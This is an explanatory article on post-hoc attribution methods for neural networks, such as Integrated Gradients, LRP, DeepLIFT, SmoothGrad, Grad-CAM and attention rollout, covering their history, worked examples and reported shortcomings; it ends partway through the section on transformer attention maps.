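# Post-hoc attribution explanations of neural networks in 2021–2022 and their reported shortcomings

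## What attribution methods are and what they promised

Attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. In 2021 and 2022 they were the most common way to explain neural networks, and they included saliency maps, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME, and SHAP.

Post-hoc attribution methods explain a classifier *f* that is already trained, such as a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. Given an input *x*, the classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. An attribution for one class is a list of numbers φ₁, …, φ_d, one for each of the *d* features of *x*. A feature can be a pixel, a patch of an image, a word or a column of a table. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced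 LIME, gives the example of a model that diagnoses a patient with flu. "Sneeze" and "headache" get scores in favour of the diagnosis, and "no fatigue" gets a score against it. For an image, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits rather than the probabilities users see, because a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. The paper also points out that a linear model would need hardly any explaining: if the score is *w·x + b*, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, and attribution methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

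Attribution methods are all post-hoc, meaning that they explain a finished model that was not designed to be readable. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Post-hoc explanation lets an organisation keep its most accurate model, but the explanation is separate from the model and may not match how the model works.

Attributions are also local, meaning that they explain the model's output for one input rather than its overall (global) behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter a great deal globally and hardly at all for a particular input, or the reverse. Users often average many local attributions to get a global picture. This is reasonable for tables, since the "income" column means income in every row, but it does not work for images. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports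 an interview with a company that detects drivers' facial expressions on video. Its engineers could study the heatmaps for one clip but found no useful way to combine heatmaps across 100 million frames.

Methods also differ in the access they need. Some use gradients, which measure how fast the logit changes as each pixel changes, and for those a user must have the network itself. Others need only the outputs: they alter the input, run the model again and compare, so they work on any model at all. Many methods on both sides also need a baseline, a reference input that stands for a feature being absent, such as an all-black image. Integrated Gradients and SHAP use the baseline to guarantee completeness, the property that the scores add up to the model's output minus its output (or average output) at the baseline:

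φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = *f*(*x*) − *f*(baseline)

### From two papers in 2013 to standard software

*Salience Maps*, a set of lecture notes (Bau, 2024), traces the need for post-hoc methods to 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin. Older interpretable models connected meaningful variables, such as age or heart rate, to the output by simple steps. AlexNet instead processed pixels, which are meaningless individually, through long computations that nobody could follow.

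In November 2013 Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a small grey square across an image and recorded how far the class score fell at each position. Bau recounts that the score for "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face. A month later Simonyan and colleagues published a much faster method, the "class saliency map", which computes the gradient of the class logit with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass. They then used the maps to find objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was respectable for a network trained only on class labels, without bounding boxes. But the result measured whether the maps located the object, not whether the network had used those pixels to decide, and the two were easy to confuse from the beginning.

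LIME followed in 2016, and Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and SHAP in 2017. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) presented Facebook's library for PyTorch, a popular framework for building networks. The library gave many methods a common interface, so users could easily switch between them. Its developers cautioned that visual explanations can mislead and that users must choose the baseline carefully. The Python package shap did the same for Shapley-based scores, and *midr* (2025), which presents a rival tool, calls it the most widely recognised implementation of SHAP. By October 2021, there were enough tools for *TorchEsegeta* (2021) to combine seven existing libraries into a framework for image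 models.

By then, feature scores dominated both research and practice. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that each introduced an explanation method. Feature importance was the most common type of explanation, and most of the methods explained single predictions. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that feature importance was also the most common technique in industry, with Shapley values its most common form. No interviewee reported deploying a global method.

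Attribution methods were usually applied to classifiers of images or tabular data. Images came first because the networks that needed explaining were image networks, and people can look at a heatmap over a photograph without training. Kokhlikyan and colleagues complained in 2020 that research on understanding models still focused largely on computer vision. Tables suit the methods because each column already has a meaning and there are few columns. Bau notes that SHAP works best with a few variables, because the Shapley calculation considers every combination of them. Banks and hospitals also keep their records in tables. Text was a recognised third kind of data, but in some fields it was much less common. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 35 studies with tables, 27 with images and 4 with text.

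### Five promises

People expected several different things of these scores. A method can keep one promise and break another, so each needs its own evidence.

An attribution is meant to show what a prediction relied on. *Reading Race* (2021), which investigated networks that can tell a patient's race from medical images, used attributions in a typical way. It generated Grad-CAM heatmaps and asked five radiologists to look for the part of the body that carried the information. To check the maps, it also covered the highlighted regions of chest X-rays and ran the model again.

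Others relied more heavily on the attribution values. In a 2021 *Nature* study, Ruishan Liu and colleagues from Stanford and Genentech examined which eligibility rules for lung-cancer trials could be dropped. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), the team analyzed the records of 61,094 patients and concluded that several common exclusion rules had minimal effect on patients' risk, and that looser rules could double the number who qualify. The features were the eligibility rules, and the output was a trial's hazard ratio, which compares the rate of deaths under two treatments, rather than a classifier's logit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) quote the team's use of "Shapley values close to zero" to identify rules that "had no effect on the hazard ratio". As *The role of artificial intelligence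 in hastening time to recruitment* explains, each value is an average of what one rule adds to the ratio, over all combinations of rules. An average near zero can mean that the rule never matters, or that it raises the ratio in some combinations and lowers it in others. Reading zero as "no effect" therefore requires an extra assumption, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite this study as an example of an interpretation that the mathematics does not justify in general.

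A second promise is to expose spurious signals, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with the task. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME's explanations put weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier scored only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) describes a similar investigation of chest X-rays, in which explanation techniques, together with image-generating networks, revealed that high-scoring COVID-19 detectors often relied on unwanted shortcuts.

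The third promise was "algorithmic recourse", which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. Someone refused a bank loan, for example, might conclude from a large negative attribution for "credit score" that a higher score would help. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026), on spotting job advertisements that lead to labour exploitation, reads attributions in a similar way, taking the sign of a SHAP value to indicate whether a feature's presence raises or lowers the predicted risk. Actual use of attributions for recourse is harder to find. In Bhatt and colleagues' interviews, the organisation that wanted to tell Medicare applicants how to correct their forms instead used counterfactual explanations, which search for the nearest input with a different outcome. Another firm in the interviews used Shapley values to let customer-support staff at banks tell applicants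 what went into a decision, but its sample message, "55% of the decision was decided by your age", cites a factor that applicants cannot change.

Attribution methods also promised to help people decide when to trust a model. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, wrote that interpretable predictions "engender appropriate trust". Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. For trust of either kind to be appropriate, a good explanation should sometimes lower a person's confidence. *CovidAID* (2020), which described an early COVID-19 detector, offered saliency maps as an extra check against over-fitting and as a way to see whether the model attended to the features a radiologist would look for.

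Finally, explanations were supposed to satisfy people who demand them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Banks' internal auditors also demand explanations, and Bhatt and colleagues describe risk analysts who review Shapley values before a credit model is deployed. They also report that explainability sometimes became a formality to satisfy management. Explanations mostly went to the engineers who had built the model and rarely reached the people affected by its decisions. They helped engineers with debugging but did not give the public the transparency that had been promised and that the law is meant to provide.

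### The husky and the wolf

The best-known demonstration of these promises, in the LIME paper, concerns both spurious signals and trust. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and fitted a logistic regression to features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

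Twenty-seven graduate students who had each taken at least one machine-learning course first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but a husky on snow was labeled a wolf, and a wolf without snow was labeled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow in the photograph of the misclassified husky, and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

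This is decent evidence for a fairly narrow claim. The same students looked at the same ten pictures twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. Almost half had already suspected the snow. The flaw was also very easy to see, because a single signal determined the predictions, filled a visible region, and had an everyday name. The authors note the small sample, and a later user study used husky and wolf images again.

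### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heatmap that highlights the snow was the right explanation because the classifier used the snow. It looks wrong because an expert would look at the animal instead. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction.

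An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the explanations that look better, and they make better decisions, even though the highlights misrepresent what the classifier relied on. So a study in which users improve does not establish that the explanations are faithful. Where faithfulness matters in itself, a convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

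Researchers had often judged explanations by eye. In Nauta and colleagues' review, one in three papers supported their new method with only anecdotal examples, and one in five ran a study with users. The organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed generally treated the judgement of domain experts as the standard for a correct explanation. But looking at a heatmap cannot show whether the explanation is correct, because an odd heatmap may come from a bad model or a bad explanation method, and the two look alike.

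Faithfulness is difficult to test because there is no record of the model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. Researchers use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method could always be faithful. An explanation is much simpler than the model it explains, so it must leave something out, and for some inputs the omission will matter. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

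## Maps computed from gradients, activations and attention

The methods in this family compute heatmaps from a network's gradients, internal activations or attention weights. Heatmaps that look alike can come from very different quantities, and how faithful an attribution can be depends first on what the method computes.

A network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values from the layer below by weights, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum *z*. The result is the unit's activation. The most common function is the ReLU, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A backward pass uses backpropagation, which is also used to train networks. It starts from one output and applies the chain rule downwards, layer by layer, to get that output's derivatives.

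### The gradient, alone and multiplied by the input

Simonyan and colleagues relied on the fact that a curve looks straight from close up. Near the image *x*, the logit S_c of class *c* is approximately a linear function of the pixels, with the derivatives as its weights. Their map shows the size of each derivative:

M_i = |∂S_c(*x*)/∂x_i|

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel's red, green and blue values and kept the largest of the three. It averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would change the class score a lot. Such pixels were expected to lie on the object, but not to cover all of it. For the localisation contest, the paper used the colours of the highlighted pixels to extend the region before drawing a box around it.

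Taking the absolute value of the gradient removes the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) excluded these maps from their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* for that reason. But Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggested this was because brightening a ball lowers the score if the ball is dark on a bright background and raises it if the ball is white on a dark background, though both are balls. They also found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and that a map can look almost entirely black unless the software caps these values, so what a viewer sees depends partly on display settings.

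A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, not how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments, where capital after ten years equals 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But an investor who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000, $105,000 of it from the first.

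Gradient times input is meant to measure the contribution:

φ_i = x_i × ∂S_c(*x*)/∂x_i

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes multiplying the gradient by the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input dropped to zero. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the input drops, which is rarely true for a deep network. The resulting maps are sharper than plain gradient maps, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself, since an edge in the image produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. If zero stands for black, black pixels also always score zero, so the map would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognised it correctly.

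### Saturation and completeness, worked by hand

Both of these methods fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a very small example, a network with one input and one ReLU:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

At *x* = 0 the ReLU gives 1, so the output is 0. As *x* increases from 0 to 1, so does the output. When *x* exceeds 1, the ReLU's input 1 − *x* is negative, so the ReLU gives 0 and the output stays at 1.

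When *x*, the only feature, goes from the baseline of 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Both methods therefore give *x* no credit for the change.

An input's gradient can be zero even when the network relies on that input. This is called saturation, and it happens easily when a network has more evidence than it needs, as when either eye might be enough to recognise a dog. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until it reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs equal 1, either alone would be enough to bring the output to 1, so both gradients are zero. Deleting one input also leaves the output unchanged, so hiding one feature at a time has the same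 problem.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, measures the slope all the way from the baseline *x′* to the input:

IG_i(*x*) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂x_i dα

In Integrated Gradients, the user picks a baseline and makes a series of inputs on the straight line between it and the real input. If the real input is a photograph and the baseline is black, these are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness. The software computes the gradient for each copy, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the real input and the baseline.

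In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. In the version with two inputs, each gets ½.

Integrated Gradients is always complete in this way. On each small step along the line, the output changes by the sum, over all features, of slope times distance moved. Each feature's attribution is the total of its contributions over all the steps, so the attributions add up to the whole change from *f*(*x′*) to *f*(*x*).

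Software approximates the integral with a finite sum, which introduces an error. In the example, the slopes at five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give a score of 0.8 instead of 1. A hundred points give 0.98 if the slope at the corner counts as zero. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise developers to check the total against the change in output and to add points if the two do not match.

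Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in the model's output, which determines the answer when there is only one feature. With thousands of pixels, many different ways of dividing that total are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP, gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective", and later proofs about complete methods show a more fundamental problem.

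Most of the demonstrations were attributions that looked right. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the scores were concentrated on a few spots that seemed to be lesions. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, "how many" counted as evidence for a numeric answer, but "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no answer, which is clearly an accident of the data. The most convincing case comes from chemistry, because the attribution led to a fact about the network that people could confirm by other means. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, which led to the discovery that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

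### Choosing the baseline

The answer of 1 in the worked example depends on starting from 0. The same function at the same input gives other scores from other baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Distance to *x* = 2 | Average slope | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row satisfies completeness, and every score is correct, but each uses a different baseline. Relative to a baseline of 1, the input made no difference to the output, so its score is zero.

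Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the network's score is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, because a picture of a microscope can be altered very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions computed from the altered picture would partly reflect that picture. For photographs, a black image is a suitable baseline. Random noise also qualifies, though black may give cleaner edges. For text, they replace each word's vector with a vector of zeros. No real word has that vector, but training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector can reasonably represent a word with no importance.

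A black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, because the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so the black ball disappears here as well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, add that zero often has a meaning of its own in tables. In a "previous loans" column, for example, it means that the applicant has had no loans, not that the information is missing. Their review lists blurred images, random pixels, and the image farthest from the input as alternatives, each with its own drawbacks. Expected Gradients averages over many baselines drawn from a distribution, such as the training data, so the user has to choose a distribution instead of a single baseline. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output over those baselines.

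The straight line is also a choice, though Sundararajan and colleagues proved that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to features with equal values and interchangeable roles. That is a good reason to use it by default, but it doesn't establish how the network behaves on the half-bright photographs along the way. Wang and colleagues report that the output often jumps early on the line and then levels off, and that gradients from the level part still make up a noticeable share of the final scores. The level part adds nothing in the one-input example, but in a real network individual pixels can collect positive and negative scores there that nearly cancel in the total and remain visible as speckle.

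Several later methods change the path to reduce this. One stops before the output levels off, and another moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) introduce the image's broad structure before its fine texture and report cleaner maps. They acknowledge that the mathematics behind their path does not make the scores faithful, and that the same is true of the straight line. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions of this kind. They want studies to report the baseline and path along with the heatmap, which seems like a minimum given the table above.

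### Relevance passed down layer by layer

A different approach starts from the output and divides it up on the way down. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, first gives the chosen output unit a relevance equal to its own value. Each unit then hands its relevance to the units below in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. If a unit with relevance 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, and had no bias, it passes down 4 and 2. In symbols, for a unit *i* with activation a_i and connections w_ij to the units *j* above it:

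r_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / (Σ_k a_k w_kj + b_j)] × r_j

A small ε in the denominator prevents division by zero. The method is appealing because the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from the share that goes to the biases.

In a 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues showed that for networks built from ReLUs, this LRP rule gives exactly gradient times input when ε is negligible. The denominator in each layer is the activation of the unit above, and the same activation appears as a numerator one layer higher, so the two cancel, leaving only the input and the weights along the active connections. This version of LRP therefore also gives 0 in the worked example and assigns the whole output to the constant 1. The proof does not cover other LRP rules.

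DeepLIFT, from the same group, fixes this by using a baseline, which its developers call a reference. It runs the network on both the input and the reference and records the difference in each unit's activation. At each nonlinear unit, its main rule, Rescale, replaces the slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the example, as *x* goes from 0 to 2, 1 − *x* falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is ½, so the attribution to *x* is 2 × ½ = 1, the same as with Integrated Gradients but computed in a single backward pass.

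Ancona and colleagues put these methods into one scheme. All three multiply weights along every route from the input to the output and differ in the factor they use at each nonlinear function *h*, where *z* is the value going in and *z̄* is the same value for the reference:

| Method | Factor at each nonlinear function | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | *h*′(*z*) | input |
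| LRP (ε rule) | *h*(*z*) / *z* | input |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (*h*(*z*) − *h*(*z̄*)) / (*z* − *z̄*) | input minus reference |

The table also shows one reason LRP can fail. Some activation functions, such as the sigmoid, are not zero at *z* = 0, so *h*(*z*)/*z* becomes very large for small *z*. In experiments by Ancona and colleagues, the relevance then concentrated on a few features and the maps were meaningless.

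Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on DNA sequences in which they had planted the signal. In the 2016 version of the paper, a network had to recognise sequences that contained both "GATA" and "CAGATG". In the example they show, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA. They stress that the reference input must suit the problem. For DNA, they used either the background frequencies of the four letters or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence.

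DeepLIFT's main theoretical weakness is that two networks with identical outputs can get different explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues call the property it lacks implementation invariance, and they built a pair of networks to show this:

Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two give the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 that output is 1, and from a baseline of (0, 0), where it is 0, the scores for x₁ and x₂ are as follows:

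| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Gradient times input gives both networks the same attributions, but they add up to 2 when the output changed by 1. DeepLIFT's attributions add up correctly for both networks but divide the total differently among the inputs. LRP also fails the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attributions, while *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the methods that meet it. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training could produce either network by accident, and that an explanation should not depend on which one it produced. This is reasonable for an explanation of which inputs mattered, but less clearly so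 for an explanation of how the network computes its answer, since the two networks compute it differently.

DeepLIFT's developers acknowledge that its Rescale rule can mislead. When a network computes the smaller of two numbers, the rule gives all the credit to one of them, as Integrated Gradients does. They therefore added a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT is faster than Integrated Gradients and usually approximates it well, except in networks that multiply internal values together, as the gates in older language models do. In those networks, DeepLIFT also fails to satisfy completeness. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, they found that all the gradient-based methods they compared were poor at predicting whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

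### Cleaner pictures: SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation

Speckle bothered people more than saturation did because it was visible. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the network might really use the scattered pixels, but they guessed that the speckle appears because the gradient fluctuates sharply with very small changes to the input. To illustrate this, they moved from an image to a slightly altered copy that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely.

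If those swings are meaningless, averaging should remove them. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image *n* times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

φ(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ_k ∂S_c(*x* + ε_k)/∂*x*

Each ε_k is a separate sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The team got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The same averaging can be applied to Integrated Gradients or any other gradient method.

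The evidence that SmoothGrad helps was visual. Its developers looked at 200 random images and found its highlights more coherent than those of plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They also judged that it better separated two objects in the same picture. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth to measure against, and that the noise might work for some other reason, such as affecting some textures more than others. SmoothGrad makes maps that people prefer, but those maps don't necessarily represent the network more accurately.

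Averaging over noisy copies also doesn't fix saturation. In the worked example at *x* = 2, noise with σ = 0.4 moves fewer than one copy in a hundred below 1, where the slope is not zero, so the expected score is about 0.006. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that the added noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values. The gradients from these invalid images add new noise to the map, and the paper estimates its share at up to 12.6%.

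Guided Backpropagation gets its sharp pictures by changing the backward pass itself. It comes from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), a paper on networks without pooling layers, which needed a way to display what individual units respond to. Ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through a ReLU only if the unit was active on the way up. Zeiler and Fergus had earlier used a "deconvolutional" network, which instead lets the signal through only if the signal is positive. Guided Backpropagation requires both:

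R_below = R_above if *z* > 0 and R_above > 0; otherwise 0

Guided Backpropagation produces crisp outlines of eyes, ears and fur, which the paper presents as sharper than those of earlier methods. The paper also notes that the result is not a true gradient. Because the method discards every negative signal, its map cannot show evidence against a class. In Network A above, when x₁ is 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0, but Guided Backpropagation gives x₂ a score of zero throughout. Smilkov and colleagues found that it produced the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, but tended to fail on images with plain backgrounds and was the worst at telling two objects apart. Later tests with randomised weights gave even less favourable results.

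### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives up fine detail and scores regions of the image instead of pixels. It is made for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small pattern detectors across the image. The output of one detector is a channel, a small grid that records how strongly its pattern appears in each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its channels tend to respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, and still keep track of where they are. The method has four steps:

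1. Run the image through the network and record every channel Aᵏ of that layer.
2. Backpropagate the class logit y_c to this layer and average the gradient over all *Z* positions of each channel: α_k = (1/*Z*) × Σ_ij ∂y_c/∂Aᵏ_ij.
3. Add up the channels with these weights and set negative results to zero: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k Aᵏ).
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and lay it over the picture.

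Suppose one channel responds to whiskers with a strength of 4 in the top left corner, and another responds to wheels with a strength of 3 in the bottom right. If their average gradients for the class "cat" are 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −3 in the bottom right. The ReLU sets the −3 to zero, so only the whiskers stay on the map. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because they wanted only evidence for the class, and they found that without it the map sometimes highlighted other objects too.

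Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they are computed from the last convolutional layer, which has a low resolution. In VGG-16 and AlexNet, the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, this layer is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. The software interpolates between these 196 values to produce smooth blobs, whose exact edges are not meaningful. A map can show that the cat region counted for "tiger cat" but not whether the stripes did. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to recover the detail by multiplying the map by a Guided Backpropagation map, but this also introduces that method's faults.

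Grad-CAM's maps depend clearly on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted whichever animal was being explained, while Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for both. When a model that answers questions about pictures was asked the colour of a fire hydrant, Grad-CAM highlighted the hydrant's red lower part for the answer "red" and its cap for "yellow". Boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps missed the object for the network's top guess in 56.5% of ImageNet images, against 61.1% for boxes based on the plain gradient. CAM, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, had an error of 57.2% but required modifying and retraining the network.

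The developers also used the maps to find a bias. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on 250 images of each from a search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%. The maps prompted a useful check, although counting men and women in the training set would have found the same problem.

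The Grad-CAM paper makes a weaker case for faithfulness. It compares Grad-CAM with occlusion maps, which Zeiler and Fergus made by covering parts of an image with a grey square, and reports a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.168, and the paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods. But 0.254 is still a low correlation, and occlusion has its own problems.

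The Grad-CAM team also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner". The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still highlighted the right places, which the team presented as robustness. It could equally be a reason for caution, because the maps stayed the same even though the network's decision had changed completely. The maps show where a class's patterns are, even when the network gives that class almost no chance.

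The averaging in Grad-CAM's second step is hard to defend in theory, because a channel that raises the logit in one corner and lowers it in another can get a weight near zero. The scores also do not add up to the output. Bau notes that Grad-CAM, unlike Integrated Gradients, has no simple theoretical justification and is supported by the observation that it works well in practice.

### Attention maps in transformers

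Transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many image models, contain numbers that look like ready-made attributions. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each one as a vector. In every layer, each token's vector takes in a weighted average of information from the others. The weights are the attention weights:

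A = softmax(QKᵀ/√*d*)

Q and K hold a query vector and a key vector for each token, each with *d* entries. The better the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*, the larger the weight A_ij. The softmax makes the weights in each row positive and sum to one, so a row already looks like a list of shares. A heatmap of these weights needs no extra calculation, since the network already computes them.

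Attention is only one way tokens affect the output. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point in 2017 about older networks that combined attention with a memory, through which a word could also influence the result. In a transformer, each token's own vector also bypasses the attention step, and further layers then transform it. A large weight on a token that contributes a tiny vector has little effect. Transformers have many layers, each with several parallel sets of weights called heads, so there is no single attention map. Researchers have argued at length over whether attention weights explain anything.

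Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020 in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, deals with the layers. By the upper layers, each token's vector is already a mixture of many tokens, so weight on the third position is not necessarily weight on the third word. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix I to represent the vector that each token carries forward, and multiplies the layers together:

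Ã = ½A + ½I, and rollout = Ã_L × … × Ã₂ × Ã₁

Suppose a two-layer model processes two tokens, and in the second layer the first token puts an attention weight of 0.2 on itself and 0.8 on the second token. After the mixing, these weights become 0.6 and 0.4. If the mixed rows of the first layer are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), the rollout for the first token is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 on itself and 0.34 on the second. Rollout therefore ranks the first token higher, although the second has the larger raw weight in the last layer.

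Rollout still treats attention as if it were the whole computation. It also doesn't depend on the output class, so for a given image, a transformer's rollout map is the same for "cat" as for "dog". The scores can't be negative, so evidence against an answer looks the same as evidence for it.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf added the class in 2021, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Their method first runs a version of LRP from the chosen class down through the network, which gives every attention weight a relevance R. It also computes the gradient ∇A of the class logit with respect to each attention weight. It multiplies the two, drops negative products, averages over the heads, and adds the identity:

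Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

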